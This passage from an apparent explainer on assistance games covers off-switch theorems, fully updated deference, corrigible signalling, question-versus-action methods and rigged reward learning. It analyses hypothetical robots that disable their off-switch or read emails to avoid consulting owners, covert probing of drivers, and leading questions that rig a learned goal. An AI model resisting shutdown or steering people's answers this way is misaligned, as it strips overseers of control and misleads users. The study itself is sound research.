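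In the paper-shredding example, the expected gains are 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the expected losses are 0.3 × 40 = 12, so $\Delta$ = min(7, 12) = 7. This equals the value of a truthful answer, because the robot learns from the owner's decision whether shredding is good or bad. The theorem is Good's theorem applied to an off switch.

The result depends on the robot treating the owner's decision as evidence. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of −5, or −2.5, and the robot would do better to leave the box alone. A robot that regards shutdown as a random event therefore gains nothing by keeping its off-switch working.

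### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a machine that is doing the right thing, or fail to stop one that isn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is unlikely to understand any problem with its driving.

Suppose the owner of the papers makes the wrong decision one time in five, whatever they want. The table compares the robot's choices at several credences.

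| Credence that the owner wants the papers gone | Shred at once | Leave the box | Wait for an owner who never errs | Wait for an owner who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −20 | 0 | 4 | −1.6 |
| 0.70 | −5 | 0 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.8 |

At a credence of 0.7, deferring to the fallible owner is worth 3.2, which is still better than leaving the box. At 0.95, deferring is worth 7.2 and shredding at once is worth 7.5, so the robot shreds without letting the owner decide. The owner's veto would save 1.6 on average by preventing bad shredding, but lose 1.9 by preventing shredding that the owner would have been glad of. With this owner, deferring is the best choice only at credences between 0.5 and about 0.94.

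Perhaps people take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. If $\beta$ is about 7.2, the owner still blocks wanted shredding one time in five but allows unwanted shredding only about once in 250 times. Even so, the robot stops deferring at a credence of about 0.95, because most of what it loses by waiting comes from wrongful vetoes.

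They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

$\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it just as often but at random. The robot defers when its uncertainty and the person's judgement together outweigh that loss.

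A robot that ignores good evidence about what its owner wants will serve the owner badly, so designers should not simply make it as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot creates the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

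### Learning from a list of choices

The off-switch model takes the robot's credences as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an account of how the robot forms them. In a *signalling game*, one player has private information and sends a message to another. Here, the person's message is a list of choices between options, such as risotto recipes. The robot uses the list to estimate the person's utility function, then acts, does nothing or defers.

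For a robot, deferring to a rational person is always at least as good as the alternatives. If the person makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about their utility function and their judgement is good enough. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. They conclude that a rough representation of uncertainty is better than none.

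They also consider the case where consulting the person takes effort. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because it would spend effort on an answer it already has. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to attach a penalty to the messages they send the robot.

### Options that a person cannot compare

All of this assumes that the person could rank the options if they thought clearly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, drop that assumption. Suppose the owner cares about both tidiness and memories. Shredding the papers scores +10 for tidiness and −40 for memories, and leaving them scores 0 for both. Neither option is better in both respects. If the owner has to choose, the answer depends on how much weight they give each concern.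 The options tie when tidiness gets 80% of the weight and memories get 20%, so an owner whose weights vary around that point may say "shred" one day and "keep" the next.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who has to choose between incomparable options looks to a robot just like a person who makes mistakes, and that a robot that is sure of its estimate will not defer to such a person. They regard this as a flaw in the usual way of collecting data for chatbots, which makes raters pick one of two answers.

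One remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. The robot then prefers one action to another only if the first scores higher on every function. Under this rule, no alternative beats deferring to a rational person. This guarantee is weaker than the original, because the robot may be unable to rank deferring against its other options. If the person makes mistakes, whether an alternative beats deferring depends on the case.

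*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to raise a deeper objection. If some values are incommensurable, the single true utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. A robot can be unsure which utility function a person has without being unsure whether they have one. A robot with several utility functions partly avoids this problem, since it needn't weigh tidiness against memories. But it still assumes that the owner has a settled view of each, which an undecided owner may not have.

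### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem shows that waiting is best according to the robot's own credences, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the owner is forgetful and puts boxes down anywhere, but the robot still assumes the figures of 60% and 20%. It sees the box beside the recycling bin on three separate days and counts each sighting as new evidence, so its credence that the owner wants the papers gone rises from 0.7 to 0.98. It now calculates an expected value of 9.2 for shredding immediately and 7.8 for waiting for an owner who errs one time in five, so it shreds. But the three sightings were no evidence of what the owner wanted, so the expected value of shredding was still −5.

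Considering a wide range of candidate objectives protects against some such errors but not this one, because the robot had already considered both of the owner's possible wishes. It misinterpreted the owner's behaviour.

People can have false beliefs too. Benavoli and colleagues discuss work by Garber and colleagues in which the person and the machine disagree about the facts. An owner might let the robot shred old bank statements, believing that the bank keeps copies. If the bank doesn't, the owner's permission is not good evidence that shredding will turn out well. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such disagreements undermine both the original guarantee and their own, and leave the problem to future work.

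### Fully updated deference

The incentive to wait also shrinks as the robot learns. If the owner never errs, $\Delta$ is 7 when the robot's credence is 0.7, 2 when it is 0.95 and 0.4 when it is 0.99. If waiting carries a penalty of 0.5, the robot stops waiting once its credence reaches about 0.99.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, calls this "the problem of fully updated deference". An uncertain agent defers because it expects to learn something from the person, so it has no reason to defer once it expects to learn nothing more. It may still be uncertain of the goal at that point, in which case it acts on the average of its remaining candidate goals, as the averaging result shows. If the person then reaches for the switch, the agent will treat this as a mistake or will have already allowed for it.

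Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that, in their model, the robot learns about the objective only from the person's decision. A robot that could learn from other sources might disable its switch, gather evidence from them and then decide for itself. Suppose the owner's emails reveal what they want, and that reading them reduces the robot's payoff by 1, while a phone call reduces it by 2. The robot expects a net payoff of 6 from reading the emails and 5 from calling, so it reads the emails and acts without consulting the owner.

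An agent that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer, because it will do what they want anyway. This answers the objection only if the agent's model is right. The forgetful owner's robot had also learned everything it expected to learn, but its model was wrong, and its confidence made it harder to correct when correction mattered most.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a person may know facts that the robot lacks. Even a robot that knew exactly what its owner valued could be about to shred the wrong box. The robot therefore has a reason to keep listening to its owner, but only as long as it recognises that it might be missing something.

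Benavoli and colleagues propose a different response, which doesn't rely on uncertainty to make the robot obey. They give shutdown commands *lexical priority*, meaning that the robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the command, and considers its task only to break ties. A large bonus for compliance wouldn't be enough. If obeying earned 50 points, the robot could still earn more by shredding six boxes at 10 points each.

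Under this rule the robot complies however sure it is about the owner's wishes, so full updating no longer matters. But designers have to build in the obedience, because it no longer comes from the robot's uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues show why ordinary data about people's preferences may fail to teach it. They also acknowledge that strict priority works badly for vaguer rules. A robot with an absolute ban on killing could never drive a car, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is more manageable because the command is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as an airline does by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

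### Correcting a robot in one move

A robot can be impossible to correct even when nobody disables its off-switch. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with building blocks. A person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, and the "tall" shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

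Suppose the robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must put a block at the side, whereas someone who wants the tall shape could start with either block. If the robot's credence in the wide shape is $b$, seeing a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

A starting credence of 0.2 rises to only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Starting with the top block would not help the person either. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape has no move that will get it.

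A pragmatic robot also considers what a person would do if they knew that the robot was inferring their goal from their move. Someone who wanted the tall shape would start with the top block, because that leaves no doubt. If the person starts with a block at the side instead, the robot concludes that they want the wide shape, however unlikely this seemed beforehand. This lets the person get either shape.

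Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning produces the best possible pair of policies in any game where each goal has its own signal and sending that signal loses no reward. Their algorithm finds this solution about as quickly as it could plan if the goal were already known. The proof assumes that both players know the robot's starting credences and that the person is almost perfectly rational. They checked the result on the block game with simulated people.

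The pragmatic robot's advantage also depends on the person signalling. At a starting credence of 0.2, it earns an average of 2 points with a person who signals but only 1.2 with one who builds as if alone, because it misreads half of those who want the tall shape. The simpler robot averages 1.6 with either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do. But in this case, a person who isn't trying to signal would be better off with a less responsive robot.

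### An assistant for building houses

Earlier researchers had mostly solved assistance games with about ten candidate goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$. In their game, set in a version of Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Every correct change to the blocks earns a point, and every incorrect one loses a point.

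A standard reinforcement learning algorithm had to work out the plan and learn how to help at the same time, and its best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates these tasks. A neural network predicts both the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses the predictions to choose the assistant's move. The method requires a realistic model of people, which Laidlaw and colleagues built by combining planning with imitation of five volunteers. They did this because models that assumed near-perfect play built much faster than the volunteers and predicted their actions poorly.

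With this simulated person as its partner, the assistant built 26% of the house, and the person needed about 179 actions instead of 245 alone. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3% and saved the person about four actions. In a study with real people, participants rated *AssistanceZero* 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how *AssistanceZero* learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

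This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while it is still unsure of the goal. It is weaker evidence against current methods for training chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant only with the imitation stage of such training. They thought the stage that uses human ratings would be hard to apply to Minecraft. The experiment did not test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off. In one variant, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more useful, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

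### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The Minecraft assistant has no performance guarantee, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove one for a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the person has a preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Neither player initially knows what the other's actions mean, so they have to develop a code as they play.

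Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' average reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Their algorithms ensure that the players eventually reach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of that benchmark. The problem is hard because the assistant can attach only one response to each of the person's actions. If the person has more preferences than actions, the players must decide which preferences to serve well, and the number of possible codes grows exponentially. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

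The general method takes roughly 16 times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall from that 63%. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing policy changes, halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many. No method can do much better than that.

The guarantee requires two strong assumptions. First, the person's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant's actions cannot affect it. (The section "When the agent can steer what it learns about its goal" discusses the problems that arise when they can.) Second, the assistant must see the reward after every round. The household robot sees only a heap of shreds, so it could use these algorithms only if the owner told it each time how well it had done.

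## How machines choose between asking, probing and acting

A machine that can't see how well it has done needs other evidence of what people want. It can ask them, or it can do the job and accept correction. It can also *probe*, which means doing something partly to see how a person reacts.

The robot with the box of papers could ask by phoning the owner, which lowers its reward by 2 and gets a truthful answer. It could probe by running the shredder empty, and then shred the papers if nobody comes. Suppose the noise lowers its reward by 0.5, and the owner comes 90% of the time if they want the papers kept and 20% of the time if they want them gone. Or it could act by putting the papers in the recycling bin. Suppose this is as good as shredding for an owner who wants them gone, and an owner who wants them kept always fetches them before collection day, with a penalty of 3 for the trouble.

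| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Phones the owner | 7 − 2 | 5.0 |
| Runs the empty shredder | 0.56 × 10 − 0.03 × 40 − 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Puts the papers in the recycling bin | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 | 6.1 |

With these figures the robot should use the recycling bin. If the owner didn't mind phone calls, it should phone.

### Cars that nudge other drivers

A driver who wants to change lanes may not know whether the car alongside will make room. The driver can find out by drifting slightly towards the other lane and seeing how the other car responds. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car designed to plan such moves. Most earlier systems only watched people and updated their estimates.

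This car is certain of its own objective but uncertain whether the other driver is attentive or distracted, and the answer affects what it can safely do. Sadigh and colleagues intend the method to work for any hidden fact that changes how people react, including their goals.

For each manoeuvre it considers, the car predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would respond. If the two responses would differ, seeing the real one will reduce the car's uncertainty. Write $H(b_t)$ for the entropy of the car's credences before the manoeuvre and $H(b_{t+1})$ for their entropy afterwards. The car looks for the manoeuvre with the highest expected value of

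$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

where $r_{\text{goal}}$ scores the driving itself, including how well the car avoids collisions, and $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts. The car plans a short way ahead, makes the first move, watches the response and plans again. To predict responses, Sadigh and colleagues fitted a reward function to the way people drove in a simulator. They then made a distracted version of it by giving less weight to avoiding collisions.

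An ideal planner wouldn't need $\lambda$, because it would calculate how much the information would improve its later driving. That calculation is too slow for a moving car, so the formula rewards information directly, and the researchers chose $\lambda$ by experiment. The car may therefore act to gather information that makes no difference to its driving.

Sadigh and colleagues tested three ways for an autonomous car to probe a human driver: drifting towards the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver, and inching into an intersection. Eight people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they watched the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. A comparison version of the car only tried to avoid collisions and learned from whatever it happened to observe.

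Across both versions, the average credence that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car did better than the watching car with both kinds of driver. When the probing car cut in or braked, attentive drivers kept a larger distance than distracted ones. There was little difference when the car did neither.

A better estimate of the driver is useful only if the car then drives better. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a longer version of the work, that probing also made the car more efficient.

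Probing helps less when people are already reacting to one another. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that moves through a crowd and estimates each person's personality from how they walk around it and each other. In simulation, probing reduced the average error by 29% compared with watching. In one simulated space, a ring-shaped corridor, probing halved the error with one other person present but reduced it by only 13% with 100.

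### Steering people towards revealing choices

A reaction reveals a person's goal only if people with other goals would have reacted differently. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter, so a robot that watches them mix learns little. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use the term *critical decision point* for a situation in which different goals call for different next actions. They score a situation $s$ by

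$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(s), \pi_j(s)\big),$$

where $\pi_i(s)$ gives the probabilities of a person's next action if they have goal $i$, and $D$ measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. The sum covers every pair of goals.

Suppose a person and a robot have brought out ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot could start filling a pan, but that would get in the way if the person wanted salad, so it fetches the remaining ingredients instead. This helps steer the person by using up the steps that both recipes share. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, and the choice shows which dish they are making.

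Ghose and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a person and a robot took turns preparing one of 30 dishes. The robot looked four moves ahead. It favoured actions that suited many recipes and would lead the person to a revealing choice. Recipes took an average of 18.7 steps when none were wasted.

| Method | Average number of extra steps |
|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues' full method | 0.70 |
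| Information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal without steering | 11.0 |

The robot that maximised information gain did badly because it committed too soon. In a trial with a real robot arm, it fetched an onion for someone making a smoothie. Ghose and colleagues blame its focus on narrowing down the list of recipes, but their version of this method also rewarded the robot for helping with whichever recipe looked most likely, which early on was often the wrong one. The full method favoured steps such as fetching water, which smoothies, oatmeal and stew all need. Some of its advantage may therefore come from helping with many possible goals at once rather than from a better way of seeking information.

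The same idea worked against a person trying to keep a goal secret. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot let the hider see it, which made the hider flee towards a junction. It then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In trials with real robots, the robot caught the hider in an average of 27 steps. A robot that only chased the hider took 24 more steps, and one that explored at random took 39 more.

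The evidence has limits. In the trials with real robots, a researcher played the cook and controlled the hider. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and every dish they made was on the robot's list. The robot also had to act on every turn. If it could have waited, it might have learned which dish the cook was making without steering them.

### Showing the designer where an objective fails

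A machine can also seek evidence from the person who writes its objective. The designer of a self-driving car usually writes a reward function that works in the traffic situations she has thought of, then revises it when the car misbehaves in a new one. Some failures may appear only after the car is on the road. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the machine looks for them during development.

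The machine assumes that the designer probably chose a function that produces good driving in the situations she considered, but it remains uncertain about what she would want in others. It then searches for a new situation in which her response would be most informative and shows it to her. She revises the function, and the machine updates its credences and searches again.

With He and Dragan's method, the coffee-making robot in Hadfield-Menell's example could resolve its doubt about black-market beans by showing the designer a case with a black-market supplier before anyone drank the coffee.

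He and Dragan tested the method with simulated designers and robotics experts on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane around other cars and obstacles. The method found harder test cases and improved the car's driving in new situations more quickly. However, it needs a simulator or a large collection of situations to search. If the car encounters a situation unlike any in the collection, the designer will still learn of the failure too late.

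### Weighing a question against an action

Robots can learn from corrections as well as from probes. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a robot arm that treats a push from a person as evidence about how they want the task done. The arm changes the rest of its movement accordingly, so the person has to intervene less.

Software assistants face a similar choice when a request is ambiguous. Someone who asks "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" may mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. An assistant can ask which one, or answer and let the user correct it.

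*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues in September 2026, presents a method called REVOIR for making this choice. REVOIR first has a language model propose several interpretations of the request (five in the question-answering tests). The model scores each interpretation from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR rescales the scores to sum to 1 and uses them as credences.

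The model then drafts some possible questions. For each question, REVOIR simulates the reply of a user who had each interpretation in mind, updates the weights, drafts a response to the request, and estimates how good that response would be. The value of asking is the average result, minus the cost of the question and reply:

$$V_{\text{ask}} = E\big[V_{\text{act}}(b')\big] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{reply}}.$$

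Here $b'$ stands for the weights after the reply. In the question-answering tests, the user sets how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and longer messages incur a penalty.

Acting can also produce information if the user is able to correct the result. In simplified form, its value is

$$V_{\text{act}} = R(b) + P_{\text{cor}}\big(E[R(b'')] - C_{\text{correction}}\big),$$

where $R(b)$ is the expected quality of the response given the current weights, $P_{\text{cor}}$ is the probability of a correction, and $b''$ stands for the weights after one. REVOIR uses a rough estimate of $P_{\text{cor}}$, namely 1 minus the weight of the leading interpretation. If users can't make corrections, $P_{\text{cor}}$ is 0 and only $R(b)$ remains. REVOIR asks if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is higher than $V_{\text{act}}$, and otherwise acts.

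In the example of the box of papers, being able to correct a mistake makes acting more attractive than asking. A phone call disturbs every owner, while putting the papers in the recycling bin causes trouble only for the 30% of owners who want them kept. If a phone call carries a penalty of 2, acting is better as long as the penalty for fetching the papers back is below about 6.7.

But the owner has to notice the mistake. If one in ten owners who want the papers kept doesn't check the bin in time, the expected reward for putting the papers there falls from 6.1 to about 5.0, the same as for phoning. And if the robot shreds the papers, the owner can't undo the mistake.

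### What happened when users could correct the assistant

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In some runs, the conversation ended when the assistant answered. In others, the user could reject the answer and explain what they had meant. The table gives averages per conversation for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model.

| Method | Questions, if users can't correct | Questions, if users can correct | Questions plus corrections |
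|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.94 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| REVOIR, largest word allowance | 5.57 | 2.58 | 3.85 |
| Information gain, largest word allowance | 9.06 | 8.53 | 10.21 |
| Asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.86 | 9.91 | 11.86 |

REVOIR asked fewer questions whenever users could correct it. The total number of questions and corrections also fell at every word allowance except the smallest, where it rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The information-gain method kept asking because it doesn't measure whether a question would improve the answer.

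When users couldn't correct it, REVOIR did only slightly better than answering immediately, with a best correctness score of 0.55 compared with 0.49. A method that generated 20 candidate replies at each step and took a vote on whether to ask scored 0.56, but it processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR. For this model, REVOIR's main advantage was bothering the user less.

### Household tasks and reasoning models

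The household tests used ADAPT, a benchmark by Patel and colleagues. The assistant gets a cooking task, such as making an omelette, without knowing the user's preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. It can ask questions before or during the work. Its score is the share of the preferences it satisfies.

When REVOIR had examples of users' preferences, it satisfied 59% of preferences for users in the examples and 56% for new users. Patel and colleagues' own model, trained to ask useful questions, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, with about one eleventh of the questions. REVOIR was at a disadvantage because it had to ask everything before it started cooking. These tests did not allow corrections, so they don't show whether a household robot would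 use corrections well.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they respond. These models could ask questions but did not explicitly estimate how useful an answer would be. They asked less as their reasoning effort increased. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification at any setting above "low", and its answers did not steadily improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models put the extra effort into writing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. They saw similar trends in two other small models, but did not test the most capable models of late 2026.

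### Where REVOIR falls short

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the robot can't reach the owner but can phone the owner's two adult children. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. As before, one such answer is worth nothing, because it can't justify shredding. But if both say "gone", the robot's credence rises to 0.84 and it should shred the papers. Together, the two answers are worth

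$$0.252 \times 10 - 0.048 \times 40 = 0.6.$$

A robot that looks one question ahead values the first call at zero, so it never makes the second.

The simulated users are another weakness. As a check, nine people read some of the recorded conversations, imagined themselves as the user, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where the simulated user had rejected the answer. Several of the disputed answers looked satisfactory but didn't fit what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore accept mistakes that a simulated user would correct, which would make acting first less useful than REVOIR's tests suggest.

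When the simulated user avoided answering 20% of the time, with replies such as "just go with your best guess", REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers in the runs without corrections. In the runs with corrections, REVOIR with the smaller of the two models tested was almost as accurate as the information-gain method and asked about half as many questions.

Other recent methods train a model to ask questions that lead to better responses later in the conversation. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, these methods typically treat the burden of a question as fixed. Some, including one that Zhang, Knox and Choi published in 2025, also assume that the conversation ends with the assistant's answer. Under this second assumption, a model cannot learn that it is sometimes able to answer first and rely on the user to correct it.

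In the same tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when it answered immediately with some reasoning, scored higher than every method that asked questions, because it covered several interpretations at once. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so it probably overstates how much users would like this. Still, a short list of possibilities can be quicker to read than a question is to answer. Covering several interpretations works for information but not for the box of papers, because the robot can't both shred and keep them.

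Ghose and colleagues propose that robots use language to learn a person's general goal and the person's actions to fill in the details. Someone who says they want oatmeal has not said whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare or in what order to work. Asking about every detail would be tiresome, and the person's next few actions may supply the answers anyway.

### Whether it is acceptable to probe people

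People who answer a question know that they are giving information, but when a car drifts towards another driver's lane to see how that driver reacts, the driver may not know this and has not agreed to be tested. Critics can object that such probes are dangerous, and that they are manipulative because they provoke a reaction without revealing their purpose.

Braking in front of a driver shows whether they are paying attention, but it is most dangerous with the inattentive drivers the car most needs to identify, because they may hit it. Sadigh and colleagues therefore included collision avoidance in the car's objective. In their simulator, the car returned to its lane or braked less when the driver seemed distracted. This helps only if the car recognises distraction in time. Collision avoidance is also only one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in information could outweigh some added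 risk. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration remains a crucial problem, and that they did not test whether people would accept being probed.

The charge of manipulation fits some probes better than others. Human drivers inch forward at intersections too, and other drivers understand what they are doing. Braking on an open road just to see how the driver behind reacts is harder to defend, because that driver will reasonably think there is a hazard ahead. The hide-and-seek robot's method depends on the hider not knowing that the robot is watching. That is fair in a game where players expect tricks, but it would be much less fair in someone's home.

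Some designers have responded by making the probes gentler. Ji and colleagues suggest giving more weight to avoiding collisions and reaching the destination, so that the robot behaves more like a passer-by. This should make people more comfortable, but the robot will learn less, and people may still not know they are being tested. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) treats a lane change as two-way communication. Its planner considers what the other driver will believe about the car, as well as what the car will learn about the driver. He and Dragan's method avoids secrecy, because the designer knows that the machine is showing her test cases and why.

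Telling people about the probe is the obvious remedy, but it may change how they behave. Dragan points out that people who know a robot is learning from them start to teach it. They simplify and exaggerate, much as a gymnastics coach demonstrates a move differently from how she would perform it at the Olympics. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour could misread them, but a pragmatic robot, which expects to be taught, might learn more than it would from a secret probe.

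Probing can also change what the machine is trying to measure. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays fixed, but note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car probes them. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a similar concern about automated cars that talk to the person in the driver's seat. A car that explains a manoeuvre or prepares the driver to take over also shapes the behaviour it then observes. Feng argues that researchers need to establish what effects these interventions have, because earlier findings about drivers' attention and trust may not carry over.

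## When the agent can steer what it learns about its goal

A car that brakes to test the driver behind may accidentally make that driver more aggressive. Some agents also have a reason to change what they are measuring. If an agent will adopt whatever goal a person names, and some goals are easier to achieve than others, the agent scores higher when the person names an easy one.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Banking is easier to succeed at than medicine, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from this apparent request for advice, and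 has chosen a goal by choosing which parent to ask.

An earlier post on *rigged reward learning* describes a household robot whose owner sets a switch to "tidy" or "cook". If cooking brings more reward, the robot has a reason to set the switch to "cook" itself or to manipulate the owner into choosing it.

### A leading question about the papers

The robot with the box of papers could steer its owner's answer by how it words the question. Suppose the owner answers a neutral question truthfully, so the answer is "gone" with probability 0.7. If the robot instead asks "Shall I get rid of that old box?", every owner who wants the papers gone says yes, and so do two thirds of those who want them kept, because they are busy and have forgotten what is in the box. The probability of a yes is then 0.9.

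| How the robot uses the answer | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts it as the goal, by the robot's own score | 7 | 9 |
| Adopts it as the goal, by the owner's actual wishes | 7 | −1 |
| Treats it as evidence of the owner's wishes | 7 | 0 |

A robot that adopts the owner's answer as its goal prefers the leading question, even though it will then shred papers the owner wanted 20% of the time. If the robot instead treats the answer as evidence and knows how owners respond to leading questions, it prefers the neutral one. After a yes to the leading question, its credence that the owner wants the papers gone would be only 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Shredding is worthwhile only above 0.8, so the robot would leave the box alone whatever the owner said.

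### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

Armstrong and colleagues define a *learning process* very broadly. It is any rule that takes the full history $h$ of an agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each candidate reward function $R$. Even a robot that writes down its own goal has a learning process in this sense. The expected reward function after history $h$ is

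$$e(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R.$$

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change the average of $e(h)$ by changing its policy $\pi$. That is,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) \quad \text{is the same for every } \pi,$$

and the same holds from any later point in the history. Otherwise the process is *riggable*.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on what the world is like, so that the agent's actions can reveal the goal but not alter it. Write $\mu$ for a possible world and $P(R \mid \mu)$ for the probability that $R$ is the right goal in that world. Then

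$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the agent is only updating its credences about the world and can't expect them to move in any particular direction. For example, if the robot asks an owner whose answers are right 80% of the time, its credence in "gone" has a 0.62 chance of rising to 0.90 and a 0.38 chance of falling to 0.37. Its expected credence after asking is therefore 0.7, the same as before.

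A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*. Under an unriggable process, the expected reward function is a martingale. For any action $a$ and the observation $o$ that follows it,

$$\sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, e(hao) = e(h).$$

The robot that adopts its owner's answer violates this condition. It can expect to end up with the goal "gone" 70% or 90% of the time, depending on which question it asks.

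Whether a process is riggable also depends on what the agent believes about the world. Armstrong and colleagues show this by keeping the child's rule, "adopt the answer of whichever parent you ask", and changing only the child's beliefs about what the parents will say.

| What the child believes | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
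| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |

If the parents agree, their shared answer is a fact that the child can discover by asking either of them. If all four combinations of answers are possible, there is no such fact. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make the child certain that banking is the right goal, so banking would have to be right in this world. But asking the father would make the child equally certain of medicine. Both can't be right, so the goal must depend partly on whom the child asks.

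### Why unriggable is not enough

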